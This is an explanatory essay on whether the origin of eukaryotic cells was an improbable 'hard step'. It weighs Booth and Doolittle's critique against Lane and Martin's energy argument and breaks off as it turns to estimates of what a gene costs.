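# Booth and Doolittle on whether the origin of eukaryotes was an improbable step

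## Why is the origin of complex cells thought to have been unlikely?

Eukaryogenesis is the evolution, from simpler ancestors, of the eukaryotic cell, the kind that makes up every animal, plant and fungus. Recent estimates put its completion at about 1.7 to 1.8 billion years ago, and as far as anyone knows it happened once. Many biologists have concluded that it was improbable. The best-known defenders of that view are the biochemist Nick Lane and the evolutionary biologist William Martin. In 2015 the philosopher Austin Booth and the biologist W. Ford Doolittle published a critique of it. The dispute also matters to the search for alien civilisations, since an improbable origin of eukaryotes would help explain why we have seen no sign of them.

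### Prokaryotes, eukaryotes and mitochondria

A prokaryote is a cell without a nucleus. Prokaryotes fall into two groups, bacteria and archaea, which look alike under a microscope but have very different biochemistry. A eukaryotic cell keeps its DNA in a nucleus and has other internal compartments, an internal skeleton and a system for moving material between its parts. It is also usually far larger. According to Lane's *Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* (2011), the average single-celled eukaryote has about 15,000 times the volume of the average prokaryote. Prokaryotes have more varied chemistry, and most of the world's energy-yielding reactions occur among them. Most eukaryotes are also single cells, but all large organisms with many tissues are eukaryotes.

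Almost all eukaryotic cells contain mitochondria or remnants of them. A mitochondrion is a small compartment with a folded inner membrane. Proteins in that membrane take electrons from food molecules and pass them down a chain to oxygen. This creates a voltage across the membrane, which drives the production of ATP, the molecule that powers most of the cell's work.

Mitochondria descend from bacteria and arose through endosymbiosis, in which one organism lives inside another's cells or body to the benefit of one or both. According to Nautilus' *The Unique Merger That Made You (and Ewe, and Yew)*, the Russian biologist Konstantin Mereschkowski proposed in 1905 that some parts of the eukaryotic cell were once free-living microbes, Ivan Wallin extended the idea to mitochondria in 1923, and Lynn Margulis revived the neglected theory in 1967. Genetic comparisons later showed that mitochondrial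 DNA resembles that of free-living bacteria, and few biologists now doubt the bacterial ancestry.

The account of how the merger happened is partly a reconstruction. In the version that Martin and Miklós Müller proposed in 1998, an archaeon living on hydrogen and carbon dioxide formed a partnership with a bacterium that gave off both gases. Over time the partners became inseparable, and the bacterium became an internal part of its host. Some of the resident bacteria would have burst, and fragments of their DNA ended up in the host's genome. Once the host also had machinery to carry proteins back into the surviving bacteria, those bacteria no longer needed their own copies of the transferred genes and could lose them. Modern mitochondria still divide in two as their bacterial ancestors did, but the nucleus now holds the genes for most of the proteins they need to do so.

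Researchers agree on less of this than textbook diagrams suggest. The thirty or so specialists behind a consensus statement, *Reconstructing the last common ancestor of all eukaryotes* (Richards, Eme and colleagues, 2024), share a minimal position that at least two partners took part, an archaeon (probably an Asgard archaeon) and a relative of the alphaproteobacteria. Researchers have not settled whether the archaeon engulfed the bacterium, or whether other microbes contributed more than stray genes. In one analysis that the statement cites, only about 7% of the gene families that early eukaryotes acquired from prokaryotes looked alphaproteobacterial, and another 7% could be traced to the Asgard archaea.

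### LECA and FECA

The last eukaryotic common ancestor, or LECA, is the population from which all living eukaryotes descend. By comparing the genes of its descendants, biologists infer that it already had a nucleus, an elaborate internal skeleton, internal membranes, the genes for sexual reproduction and fully integrated mitochondria. Richards and colleagues liken it to many of the single-celled, swimming eukaryotes alive today.

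The first eukaryotic common ancestor (FECA) began the lineage that led to the last eukaryotic common ancestor (LECA), but where to place it depends on how it is defined. If eukaryotes are defined by a trait, such as the mitochondrion, FECA is the first organism that had it. If they are defined by ancestry, FECA lies where the eukaryotic lineage split from its closest living prokaryotic relatives. Because eukaryotes have both archaeal and bacterial ancestors, defining them by ancestry gives two FECAs. Neither necessarily looked more like a eukaryote than its immediate ancestors did.

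Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed recent chronology in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*. They used a molecular clock, which turns genetic differences into dates using fossils of known age. They placed the archaeal FECA at 3.05 to 2.79 billion years ago, the bacterial FECA at 2.37 to 2.13 billion, and LECA at 1.80 to 1.67 billion. The partnership that produced mitochondria was probably under way by about 2.2 billion years ago.

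Sandin, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental phylogenetics supports a steady diversification of crown eukaryotes*, used a much broader sample of living eukaryotes and reached a similar date for LECA, about 1.78 billion years ago. Their estimate moves back to 2.05 billion if one accepts *Rafatazmia*, a disputed fossil, as a true red alga. *A diverse Palaeoproterozoic microbial ecosystem implies early eukaryogenesis* (2025) lists other studies with dates from 2.39 to 0.95 billion years ago, so a date near 1.75 billion is near the centre of recent estimates but is not settled.

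On these dates, more than a billion years may separate the archaeal FECA from LECA. This interval only bounds the period in which the eukaryotic cell's features appeared, so the cell need not have taken a billion years to build, and the discovery of a closer prokaryotic relative would shorten the interval. Still, a gap this long means that "the origin of eukaryotes" covers a long series of changes. If something in that series was very improbable, it may have been a single change.

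### Three claims about one event

The eukaryotic cell has only one known origin, whereas many-celled bodies evolved from single cells dozens of times and eyes evolved repeatedly. Eukaryotes also appeared two billion years or more after prokaryotes, a delay that the biologist Thomas Cavalier-Smith attributed to the difficulty of the changes involved. Lane adds that prokaryotes hardly ever live inside other prokaryotes (in 2011 he could point to two known examples) and that no surviving lineage preserves an intermediate stage, such as a cell with a nucleus but no mitochondria in its ancestry.

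Three different claims tend to run together here: that eukaryotes arose once, that their origin was improbable, and that complex life needs them.

Hardly anyone disputes that all living eukaryotes descend from the last eukaryotic common ancestor (LECA), but eukaryotes could have arisen many times with only one lineage surviving. *Breath-giving cooperation*, a 2017 review of theories about the origin of mitochondria, gives two alternatives: either some barrier was hard to cross, or becoming a eukaryote was easy and every parallel attempt failed for some other reason.

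A merger between two microbes can be improbable per encounter but likely per planet. If it has one chance in a trillion per encounter, it is almost certain to happen on a planet with many trillions of such encounters. The prospects for life elsewhere depend on the chance per planet over the whole time it is habitable, which cannot be inferred from how rare the merger is in any one pond.

All complex life on Earth consists of eukaryotic cells, but observing this on one planet doesn't show that complex life requires them. To establish that, one has to show that prokaryotes could not have reached comparable complexity by another route.

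Lane makes all three claims, with different degrees of confidence. In his 2011 paper, he states that the common ancestor of eukaryotes arose "just once in four billion years of evolution", and he repeats this almost word for word in a later summary in *Origin of the Eukaryotic Cell* (Lane, 2017). He concedes in the 2011 paper that a single ancestor is consistent with multiple origins if the other lineages died out, but gives reasons to doubt that they did.

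Lane is more guarded about improbability than his reputation suggests. In a passage that Booth and Doolittle (2015) criticize in *Eukaryogenesis, how special really?*, he writes that if the origin of the eukaryotic cell was not a bottleneck, it was probably "a genuinely unlikely sequence of events", because it happened only once. "Bottleneck" here most naturally means a narrow passage that only one of several competing lineages survived. Lane's claim is therefore conditional and qualified by "probably", and "genuinely unlikely" is much weaker than "astronomically unlikely". If one in ten planets with life produced eukaryotes, their origin would be genuinely unlikely, but a galaxy with abundant life would still have many planets with eukaryotes.

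Lane also doesn't always locate the difficulty at the same step. In 2011 he located it at the entry of one prokaryote into another, whose "very improbability" he thought helped to explain why eukaryotes have a unique origin. Speaking to Nautilus, he supposed that this had happened thousands or millions of times and that the hard part came afterwards, when the two cells had to adapt to each other. Finding more prokaryotes inside prokaryotes would weaken the case for improbability if entry is the obstacle, but should be expected if the obstacle is the later adaptation.

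Lane's boldest claim is that complex life could not have arisen without the merger. After describing an unlikely sequence of events, he adds that he does not believe bacteria "will ever ascend the smooth ramp to sentience", on Earth or anywhere else in the universe. In 2010 he concluded that the universe should be full of bacteria but that more complex life will be rare. That conclusion requires the merger to be both improbable and necessary, since a rare merger would not make complex life rare if complex life could arise another way.

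He bases his claim of necessity on an argument about energy that he developed with Martin. They calculated that a prokaryote grown to eukaryotic size would have far too little energy per gene, and this shortage keeps prokaryotes small and simple. Mitochondria lifted the limit because they multiplied the membranes on which cells generate energy while keeping only the few genes needed to run those membranes. The host could then support a much larger genome and make many more proteins.

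### Hard steps and the Great Filter

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter gave a precise form to the idea of a step that is both improbable and necessary, in work on how long intelligent life should take to evolve. In the sense that descends from his work, a hard step has an expected waiting time longer than the period for which a planet stays habitable, and intelligent life cannot arise without it.

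A transition limits how often intelligence evolves only if it is both unlikely and necessary for intelligence. The elephant's trunk may have been very unlikely to evolve, but intelligence could evolve without it. A necessary change that happens quickly wherever there is life has little effect on the number of intelligent species. The fact that eukaryotes arose only once is evidence that their origin was unlikely, but much of the dispute is about how strong that evidence is.

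Hard steps matter to the literature on the Great Filter, the economist Robin Hanson's name for the combined improbability of all the steps from dead matter to a civilisation visible across space. The Milky Way has billions of planets and no visible civilisation but ours, so nearly all of them must fail at some step. If most planets with life never produce eukaryotes, a large part of the filter lies in humanity's past. If the origin of eukaryotes was easy, the improbability must lie in other steps, which could include some still ahead of us. A "genuinely unlikely" step may still not explain much of the filter, because to do so it would have to fail on almost every planet that reaches it.

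### The exchange of 2010 to 2015

Lane and Martin made the energy argument in *The energetics of genome complexity* (*Nature*, 2010). In a June 2011 paper, Lane extended it to explain how eukaryotes acquired large genomes and sex. That paper's named reviewers included Martin and Doolittle, so Doolittle, one of the argument's later critics, had already examined it in detail.

Booth and Doolittle published their critique in April 2015 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It grew out of a colloquium that the academy had held on symbiosis. Lane and Martin answered in August with a short letter defending the importance of mitochondria, and Booth and Doolittle replied in a letter of their own. The critique defends four theses:

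1. Discoveries among prokaryotes are filling the gap between them and eukaryotes, and this erodes the grounds for thinking that eukaryogenesis required a genuinely unlikely series of events.
2. Eukaryogenesis presents evolutionary theory with the same kind of problem as other transitions in which separate organisms become parts of a new individual.
3. Which feature of the eukaryotic cell gives eukaryotes their supposedly richer evolutionary potential is still a matter of speculation, after five decades of proposed and rejected answers.
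4. It is difficult, and may be impossible, to free the measures of eukaryotic success from eukaryocentric bias, the habit of judging success by the traits in which eukaryotes excel.

The claim that the gap between prokaryotes and eukaryotes is closing bears on whether the origin of eukaryotes was improbable. The doubts about evolutionary potential and bias bear less directly on whether complex life depended on that origin, because a critic can reject every general measure of success and still accept that no bacterium has developed technology.

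Booth and Doolittle, a philosopher and a biologist, object that biologists present simplifying claims about uniqueness and importance as if they were findings. They ask whether "special" has "more than rhetorical value" when applied to eukaryogenesis. They do not argue that the transition was likely or estimate how often it would happen on other planets. They allow that the final account may still be an unlikely sequence of events, and add that the same holds for every evolutionary story.

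Other people applied the argument to extraterrestrial life and hard steps. The day after the paper appeared, a biochemist recommended it in a post on the blog Sandwalk, *Story-telling and the origin of eukaryotes* (2015). One reader commented that the question has implications for SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, since some events in evolution may be unique or nearly so. The critique leaves that possibility open. It can lower confidence that the origin of eukaryotes was a hard step, but showing that the step was easy would take positive evidence of a short waiting time.

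## Does happening only once show that it was improbable?

The main evidence that the origin of eukaryotes was improbable is that all living eukaryotes share a single last common ancestor, LECA. Booth and Doolittle reply that other lineages with similar features may have died out or not have been found yet. Unless every eukaryotic feature appeared at once, many lineages with some or all of them probably coexisted. Cavalier-Smith took the two-billion-year delay before eukaryotes appeared as a sign that they were difficult to evolve, but Booth and Doolittle think it just as likely that one of many near-eukaryotic lineages survived, perhaps by luck.

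In Booth and Doolittle's picture, a web of lineages exchanged parts, and it looks like a single line today because most of the web is extinct. They find support in the way genes moved from the resident bacteria to the host. A bacterium has to burst to release its DNA, so one that donated a gene to the nucleus cannot be an ancestor of today's mitochondria. The transferred genes and the mitochondria must therefore have at least slightly different ancestries. Prokaryotes also pass genes between species.

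Lost lineages weaken the case for improbability only if they originated independently. If fifty near-eukaryotic lineages all branched off after one successful merger, the merger still happened only once, and the number of lineages is no evidence of how easy it was. Failed attempts can also be evidence that the step was difficult. A referee of Lane's 2011 paper thought there must have been other attempts at becoming eukaryotic, but that the hurdles were so high that only one success is known.

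A single origin is good evidence that the step was not very easy, but it hardly distinguishes a step that most planets complete from one that almost none do. If observers need eukaryotes, they will only find themselves on planets where eukaryotes originated at least once. Suppose that eukaryotes originate at random, and let λ be the expected number of independent origins on a planet in the time available. Given at least one origin, the chance of exactly one is λe^(−λ)/(1 − e^(−λ)). This is 99.5% when λ is 0.01 (almost no planets complete the step), 58% when λ is 1 (most do), and 3% when λ is 5.

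Lost lineages weaken even the evidence against an easy step. If λ, the expected number of independent origins per planet, is 5 and nine in ten lineages vanish without a trace, then 77% of planets with surviving eukaryotes would have exactly one surviving lineage. The calculation also assumes that the first origin does not affect the chance of a second, which may be false.

### Exact histories and kinds of outcome

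Booth and Doolittle's second answer is that every evolutionary story is unlikely. They call the full series of steps from LECA to the red kangaroo, or to Mozart, "laughably improbable", and neither would appear again if evolution started over. There is also no unbiased way to count steps. Some cyanobacteria grow as branching filaments with several specialised kinds of cell, and nobody can show that they needed fewer or simpler steps than marsupials did.

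This is true of exact histories, but a hard step concerns the waiting time for any outcome that would serve the same purpose on the way to intelligence. The exact history behind the human eye would not happen twice, yet image-forming eyes evolved perhaps forty times. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. If eukaryotes resemble eyes in this respect, we should expect something equivalent on most planets with life, even though their exact history is improbable. If they don't, the step may be hard. We can't tell from the remark about kangaroos which is the case, so it does not refute a hard step.

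The same distinction is also a problem for those who argue that the origin of eukaryotes was improbable. They can't just show that one particular archaeon was unlikely to join with one particular bacterium. They also have to add in the chances of other partners and other routes. Which routes count depends on what complex life needs from a cell, and Lane and Martin try to settle this with their argument about energy.

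In *Breath-giving cooperation*, István Zachar and Eörs Szathmáry repeat Booth and Doolittle's remark and add that it applies especially to eukaryogenesis, as a singular event in the history of life. This nearly reverses the remark's point. Booth and Doolittle meant that eukaryotes are not unusual in being unlikely. Treating eukaryotes as a special case because they arose only once relies on the inference in dispute.

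### Three readings of a singularity

An evolutionary singularity is an innovation that appears to have arisen only once. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) offer three possible explanations for a singularity. The innovation may have been improbable. It may have been probable, but its first occurrence prevented later ones. Or it may have arisen several times, and the evidence of the other occurrences has been lost.

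The case for lost evidence draws on a 2006 study by the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij. According to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, he reviewed 23 innovations thought to be unique, including the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language, and 55 that evolved repeatedly. Most of the unique ones were more than half a billion years old. Mills and colleagues report that the unique innovations were significantly more likely than the repeated ones to date from the Precambrian, which ended about 540 million years ago.

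Vermeij also looked at groups of species that had independently and fairly recently acquired a repeated innovation, such as the labral tooth, which some marine snails use to catch prey. Of the groups with a fossil record, 50 to 75% contained five species or fewer. Small groups die out easily, so over a billion years most of the groups that evolved a trait independently could disappear, leaving one large group that looks unique. If two closely related lineages evolved the trait at about the same time, later mutations could also overwrite the genetic differences between them, making the two origins impossible to tell apart.

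Mills and colleagues illustrate the point with *Paulinella*, an amoeba that acquired a photosynthetic compartment independently of the much older event that gave plants and algae theirs. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If these amoebae had lived and died out in the Precambrian, palaeontologists could not recognise them as a second origin of such compartments. Mills and colleagues suggest that some puzzling fossils from the middle of the Proterozoic (the eon from 2.5 to 0.54 billion years ago) might be eukaryote-like organisms that arose from separate fusions of bacteria and archaea.

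Vermeij's comparison shows that uniqueness is weak evidence when the innovation is ancient. It doesn't show that any of the 23 innovations happened twice, and the same pattern would appear if early innovations blocked their successors or if some of the early ones were the hardest. A review, *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation*, discusses Vermeij's comparison alongside work by Conte and colleagues, who found that the same genetic changes recur less often as species become more distantly related. Conte's group asked whether evolution reuses the same genetic processes, while Vermeij asked whether it produces the same adaptation by any means. Vermeij's question is more relevant to what makes a step hard.

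The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler anticipated the problem of lost evidence in 1986. They proposed that a trait coded by many genes should leave traces in the descendants of organisms that had it, even after the trait is lost, so if such a trait looks unique, it probably is. But this doesn't help with lineages that died out completely, because they left no descendants to examine.

In blocking, by contrast, the first species with an innovation spreads and improves until a newcomer with a cruder version can't get established. The best-studied example is phototrophy, the use of light for energy, which arose twice in bacteria, once with chlorophyll and once with a pigment called retinal. In models that Mills and colleagues describe, one system makes the best use of the available light and the other of each unit of protein, which leaves no room for a third. *Priority effects inhibit the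 repeated evolution of phototrophy* extends the idea to eukaryotes, suggesting that eukaryogenesis may have been fairly probable under the right conditions and then prevented itself from happening again. This is still only an analogy, since there is no comparable model of which niches the first eukaryotes filled.

Booth and Doolittle would object to this defence. They call it "ecologically naive" to suppose that eukaryotes were so efficient that they drove their near relatives to extinction, because microbes divide their surroundings into very fine niches. Mills and colleagues cite this objection but still treat competition as a possible explanation. Both groups think a single surviving lineage proves little, but they disagree about why there is only one.

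Fine niches are also a problem for Booth and Doolittle, because if so many were available, some near-eukaryotes should have survived in a few of them. Booth and Doolittle partly concede this when they call it an "abiding mystery" that LECA already had most of the defining eukaryotic features. An advantageous feature acquired early should have produced many descendant lineages, and some of those should have survived without the other features. They infer that either the decisive feature came last or the advantage required the whole combination. The second possibility gives some support to the view that the origin of eukaryotes was difficult, since one would expect a step that is advantageous only when many parts are present to be slow.

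Zachar and Szathmáry grant in *Breath-giving cooperation* that later lineages may have failed to invade niches that eukaryotes already held, but say that we should still see a phylogenetic signal of them, and we do not. Research since then has not found one. *Phylogenetic ancestry of Metamonada proteins points to a common origin of mitochondria* (2026) studied a group of eukaryotes with greatly reduced mitochondria or none, where a separate origin might have escaped notice, and found evidence favouring a common origin. However, lineages that died out completely or were blocked at the outset would leave no signal. Two or three lineages could easily vanish, so their objection has more force against a large number of lost lineages. If eukaryotes arose hundreds of times, it is hard to explain why only one lineage survives.

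Blocking can explain why there was no second origin, but it also leaves unexplained why the first came so late. Mills and colleagues explain the delay by the slow rise of oxygen, which would have delayed an otherwise easy step.

### How often do lineages merge?

Independent cases of the same kind of event would be better evidence than arguments about what may have been lost, and Booth and Doolittle offer several. For much of the second half of the twentieth century, leading theorists believed that a cell had to be able to swallow other cells before it could acquire a bacterium that lived inside it. That ability is rare among living prokaryotes. But the cells of mealybugs, which are sap-sucking insects, contain a bacterium called *Tremblaya*, which itself contains another bacterium, *Moranella*. *Tremblaya* has only 120 genes left and depends on *Moranella* to make up for many of the missing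 ones. Booth and Doolittle conclude that one prokaryote can take in another without first evolving the eukaryotic way of swallowing.

This removes an argument that entry is impossible, but it is little evidence of how often entry happens outside a eukaryotic host. Zachar and Boza (2020), in *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes*, point out that in the known cases among bacteria, either one bacterium does not truly live inside the other or both live inside a eukaryotic "overhost". In the overhost cases, the outer bacterium is so reduced that the inner one is really a symbiont of the eukaryote. They know of no living archaeon with a prokaryote inside it, and the host at the origin of eukaryotes was probably an archaeon. Even so, because looser partnerships are so common, they think other mergers between prokaryotes probably happened over billions of years. A 2024 review, *Modeling endosymbioses*,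 calls the lack of prokaryotic hosts a "glaring absence" and adds that there are no experimental systems to find out why.

Libby, Kempes and Okie (2023) used computer models in place of experiments in *Metabolic compatibility and the rarity of prokaryote endosymbioses*, one of the few studies to bear directly on probability. They took about 8,000 metabolic models from three collections. Each model predicts from a prokaryote's genome what that prokaryote can grow on. From each collection they drew 100,000 random pairs and simulated each cell living inside the other in turn. Between 56 and 66% of the combinations could grow. Most of the others could be made to grow, usually by enabling the host to transport one more compound.

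Competition was the larger obstacle, because the combined cell grew more slowly than its free-living ancestors in over 85% of the comparisons. When it did grow faster, the difference was usually smaller. In one collection, hosts that outgrew the combined cell did so by 67% on average, while combined cells that outgrew the host did so by only 19%. The combined cells also had little advantage when the food supply changed. Removing one compound from the environment affected the combined cell and both its ancestors alike in 93 to 97% of the tests.

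This result fits the version of Lane's argument in which entry is common and the hard part is what follows. It helps explain why such mergers are rare, but it does not show that a planet would have to wait billions of years for one to last. Libby and colleagues paired modern species at random, whereas real partners live together for long periods and may already depend on each other. A minority of the pairs also grew faster, and in an ocean full of microbes even a small fraction of pairings is a very large number.

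After entering the host, the symbiont has to become an organelle. Many biologists think the hardest part of that change is evolving the machinery to import proteins. This machinery arose once in mitochondria and once, separately, in the photosynthetic bodies of plants and algae, and they take this as the best evidence that each organelle arose only once. *Paulinella* seems to have evolved such a system independently. Three of the genes for its photosynthetic apparatus have moved to the nucleus, and the cell makes their proteins outside the photosynthetic compartment and then imports them. Booth and Doolittle date the start of this partnership to only some 60 million years ago, and Mills and colleagues to 90 to 140 million. Another example has emerged since 2015, the nitroplast, which is a nitrogen-fixing compartment reported as an organelle in 2024. The 2026 study of Metamonada lists both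 nitroplasts and spheroid bodies among the organelles that began as symbionts.

These cases are separate occurrences, so they do bear on probability. They lower the estimated difficulty of turning a resident into an organelle when the host is already a eukaryote, with internal membranes, a transport system and often the ability to swallow its food. *Living together*, a 2026 review, finds resident microbes in single-celled eukaryotes across the eukaryotic tree. The striking contrast with prokaryotes suggests that eukaryotic cells make good hosts. It remains unclear how hard the first such partnership was, in a host with much less of this equipment.

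Booth and Doolittle's second thesis takes the comparison beyond single cells. They class eukaryogenesis with what the biologist David Queller called egalitarian transitions, in which unrelated partners with different abilities become one reproducing unit. (In fraternal transitions, such as the origin of many-celled bodies, the partners are close relatives.) Their examples include:

- *Chlorochromatium aggregatum*, a partnership of two bacterial species. Photosynthetic cells surround a central swimming cell, which lives largely on their products and has lost much of its genome.
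- Pea aphids and the bacterium *Buchnera*, which lives in specialised cells of the insect, supplements its diet and passes from mother to offspring.
- Leaf-cutter ants and the fungus they grow for food. A young queen carries a piece of the fungus to her new nest, and the two have evolved together for about 10 million years.

Booth and Doolittle say that such partnerships vary in how stable they are and how far their functions, cells and genomes have merged. Mitochondria and their hosts are very stable and closely merged in all these ways, partly because their partnership is so old, but the difference is one of degree. This is a good answer to Lynn Margulis, who held that symbiotic mergers required biologists to revise or abandon much of Darwinian theory, but it has little to do with waiting times. A hard step could still be an ordinary kind of event taken to an extreme that evolution seldom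 reaches. Two of the three partnerships in the list have animal hosts, and the third, *Chlorochromatium*, involves only prokaryotes, but its cells remain side by side. Zachar and Szathmáry note in *Breath-giving cooperation* that no known feeding partnership between prokaryotes has led to one living permanently inside the other.

### Has the gap closed since 2015?

Booth and Doolittle predicted that biologists would one day find every step in the prevailing theory of eukaryogenesis in one prokaryote or another, either as a relative of the eukaryotic version (a homologue) or as something similar that evolved separately (an analogue). They did not expect any single surviving lineage to have all the steps.

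The prediction has held up well for homologues, mostly because of the discovery about a decade ago of the Asgard archaea, the closest known prokaryotic relatives of eukaryotes. Their genomes contain many genes once thought to be exclusively eukaryotic, including genes for an internal skeleton and for reshaping membranes. A Japanese team published the first laboratory culture in 2020. According to the review *Asgard archaea* (2026), the cells take 14 to 25 days to double in number. They turned out to be small and round, with long, sometimes branching arms, though many researchers had expected them to be complex inside. *Dynamic protrusions mediate crawling motility in Asgard archaea* (2026) reports that the few kinds grown so far share this shape, have no cell wall and can crawl.

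The skeleton is older than eukaryotes too. *Eukaryotic-like microtubules and dynamic instability of Asgard archaeal tubulins* (2026) examined proteins related to those that build microtubules, the hollow rods of the eukaryotic skeleton. Two of these proteins, from an Asgard archaeon, assembled into thin tubes that switch between growing and shrinking, as microtubules do. A drug that disrupts eukaryotic microtubules also disrupted these tubes.

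Either a homologue or an analogue would satisfy the prediction, which obscures their different implications for probability. If an Asgard archaeon and a eukaryote inherited the same protein from a shared ancestor, that protein evolved once. Finding it in the archaeon shows that it did not have to evolve during the transition to eukaryotes, so the transition required less change, but this is not evidence that another lineage would make the same transition. An analogue is evidence of that, because a solution to the same problem has evolved twice. *Paulinella*'s protein import is an analogue, but most of the evidence added from Asgard archaea since 2015 consists of homologues.

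Kay and colleagues' dates mainly concern the order of steps. When a gene duplicates, the two copies begin to diverge, so a molecular clock can date the split. Kay and colleagues dated such splits in 135 gene trees, 95 of archaeal origin and 40 of bacterial origin. About 85% of the archaeal duplications came before the host merged with the bacterium that became the mitochondrion. They conclude that the host already had an elaborate skeleton, internal membranes and the beginnings of a nucleus, though not necessarily the size or full complexity of a modern eukaryote.

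A 2026 reply, *Eukaryogenesis*, grants that they may be right about the sequence but objects that they infer a great deal from one type of analysis. The caution is reasonable, because the date of a duplication gives only the earliest time the copies could have taken on their present roles. If the sequence is right, the merger did not start the process, and the merger's improbability cannot explain why the earlier features appeared only once. The merger could still have been the rare event that completed the cell.

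The Asgard archaea also provide some evidence for difficulty. On Kay and colleagues' dates, the eukaryotic lineage split from its closest archaeal relatives nearly three billion years ago, and both sides began with much the same set of parts. One side produced eukaryotes, while the Asgard archaea grown so far are about as small and simple as ordinary prokaryotes. But biologists have grown very few of them, and a single culture with a bacterium living permanently inside an archaeon would weaken this evidence more than any number of shared proteins.

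## Did mitochondria make complex life possible?

Lane and Martin's energy argument is the main attempt to show that complex cells could not have arisen without the merger. It starts from how cells make ATP.

### The energy argument

A typical respiring bacterium makes ATP much as mitochondria do, but across the membrane around the cell, so its power depends on its surface area while its energy needs depend on its volume. If a spherical bacterium grew to 15,000 times its original volume, the size of an average single-celled eukaryote, it would be about 25 times as wide and have about 600 times the surface area. Respiring only at its surface, it would have about one twenty-fifth as much power per unit of volume.

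Some bacteria gain membrane by folding it inward. But Lane and Martin argue that a respiring membrane needs certain genes close by, so that the cell can adjust respiration quickly. Giant bacteria fit this idea. According to The Panda's Thumb's *How to afford a big sloppy genome* (2010), *Thiomargarita* can reach half a millimetre across and has 6,000 to 17,000 copies of its genome, each beside its own patch of membrane. Each copy includes many genes unrelated to respiration. Mitochondria also keep DNA beside their membranes, but this DNA has only a few genes (in humans, it codes for 13 proteins).

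The extra genes take a lot of energy mainly because the cell has to express them, that is, make the proteins they code for. Lane and Martin (2010) estimate that a growing microbe uses about 2% of its energy to copy DNA and about 75% to make proteins. A bacterium with ten times as many genes would need 20% of its present energy supply to copy them, but seven and a half times that supply to express them all at the usual level. Lane and Martin therefore compare cells by energy per gene, a cell's metabolic power divided by its number of genes. They conclude that mitochondria increased the number of proteins a cell can "evolve, inherit and express" by four to six orders of magnitude.

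### Where the figure of 200,000 comes from

The best-known number in the argument is that a eukaryotic gene has some 200,000 times as much energy as a prokaryotic one. Lane and Martin's data on 12 eukaryotes and 55 prokaryotes gave averages of 57.15 and 0.03 femtowatts per gene (a femtowatt is 10⁻¹⁵ watts), a ratio of about 1,900. The 200,000 figure compares a real eukaryote with an imaginary bacterium enlarged to eukaryotic size.

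The population geneticists Lynch and Marinov (2018), in *Response to Martin and colleagues*, wrote that the source of the factor "remains unclear". Lane and Martin's averages do give a figure of about this size, though they may have reached it differently:

1. An ordinary bacterium has about 120 femtowatts for each copy of its genome.
2. Enlarge it 15,000-fold and give it one genome copy for each original cell's worth of volume. Power per unit of volume falls 25-fold, so each copy has 4.8 femtowatts.
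3. Give each copy 20,000 genes, as in the average eukaryote in the data. Each gene then has 0.00024 femtowatts, and 57.15 is about 240,000 times as much.

On this reconstruction, a factor of about 2,000 comes from measurements and the other factor of 100 from assumptions. The result holds only for a giant bacterium that respires only at its surface and carries a eukaryote's full set of genes in every copy of its genome. Even the measured factor is rough. In a passage that Lynch and Marinov quote, Lane and Martin allow that values for microbes "differing by one or two orders of magnitude might not be meaningfully different".

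### Three objections and two letters

If mitochondria can support a genome 200,000 times larger, eukaryotes have used little of that capacity. Booth and Doolittle point out that humans have at most five times as many genes as the bacterium *E. coli*. The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* has about 12,500 genes, and *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium with a very similar way of life, has 7,316. They also cite an estimate that gene duplication only doubled the number of related genes between FECA and LECA.

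By these counts, the figure is far too large to explain gene numbers. They are weaker evidence against a version Lane gave in 2017, in which the energy also supports "far more protein synthesis from each gene". However, a large cell needs more copies of each protein to fill its volume, so this version depends on whether cells need mitochondria to become large.

Booth and Doolittle's next objection is that a bacterium might get the benefit of mitochondrial DNA without a merger, by multiplying a plasmid (a small, separate piece of DNA) that carried only the genes for respiration. Lane and Martin admit that this is possible in principle but answer that "in practice such plasmids are not found". Booth and Doolittle reply that the absence of such plasmids does not explain why they are absent. Nobody knows whether eukaryotes succeeded by luck or because of some advantage of their own.

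They are right that Lane and Martin need to give an explanation. The absence of such plasmids is still some evidence, since prokaryotes have had billions of years and enormous populations in which to evolve them. But the merger would be necessary only if such plasmids cannot work, and they may instead be absent because bacteria seldom gain anything from being large and having many genes.

Booth and Doolittle's third objection, which they think is perhaps the most telling, is that the parasite *Trichomonas vaginalis* has some 60,000 genes and most of the typical features of a eukaryotic cell, but no oxygen-respiring mitochondria. It has remnants of them called hydrogenosomes, which make ATP by fermentation and have lost their DNA.

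Martin had already answered a referee's question about eukaryotes without oxygen in *Early evolution without a tree of life* (2011). He wrote that mitochondria give their host 10,000 to 100,000 times more energy per gene, whereas oxygen contributes only a factor of 20. His answer doesn't explain *Trichomonas*, because the energy argument attributes the larger factor to respiring membranes with genes beside them, and *Trichomonas* has neither.

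Lane and Martin can still say that the ancestors of *Trichomonas* had respiring mitochondria, and that evolving new genes takes more energy than keeping them. Booth and Doolittle see no reason to believe the second claim. Lane and Martin addressed this point in a letter of August 2015. They repeated that most of the energy a gene requires goes to expressing it, with protein taking about 75% of the energy budget and DNA about 3%, and argued that inventing traits is what demands so much energy. Martin and colleagues made the same claim that year in *Endosymbiotic theories for eukaryote origin*, writing that eukaryotic novelties "had an energetic price" and that mitochondria supplied the energy. Booth and Doolittle replied that the cost of selection is deaths in the population, not energy used by cells.

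Expressing genes takes energy, but *Trichomonas* also spends energy on every gene it uses. Booth and Doolittle have the better argument about how new proteins are invented. A population can try different variants in different individuals, so no single cell has to spend energy on all the failures. Lane and Martin are right, though, that a cell spends energy on making a protein with no present use, and selection may remove the gene before it becomes useful. How much this matters depends on what share of a cell's energy one extra gene uses.

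### What one more gene costs

Lynch and Marinov (2015), in *The bioenergetic costs of a gene*, estimated the share of a cell's lifetime ATP needs that goes to a gene's DNA, RNA and protein. This share falls as cells get larger, in both bacteria and eukaryotes.

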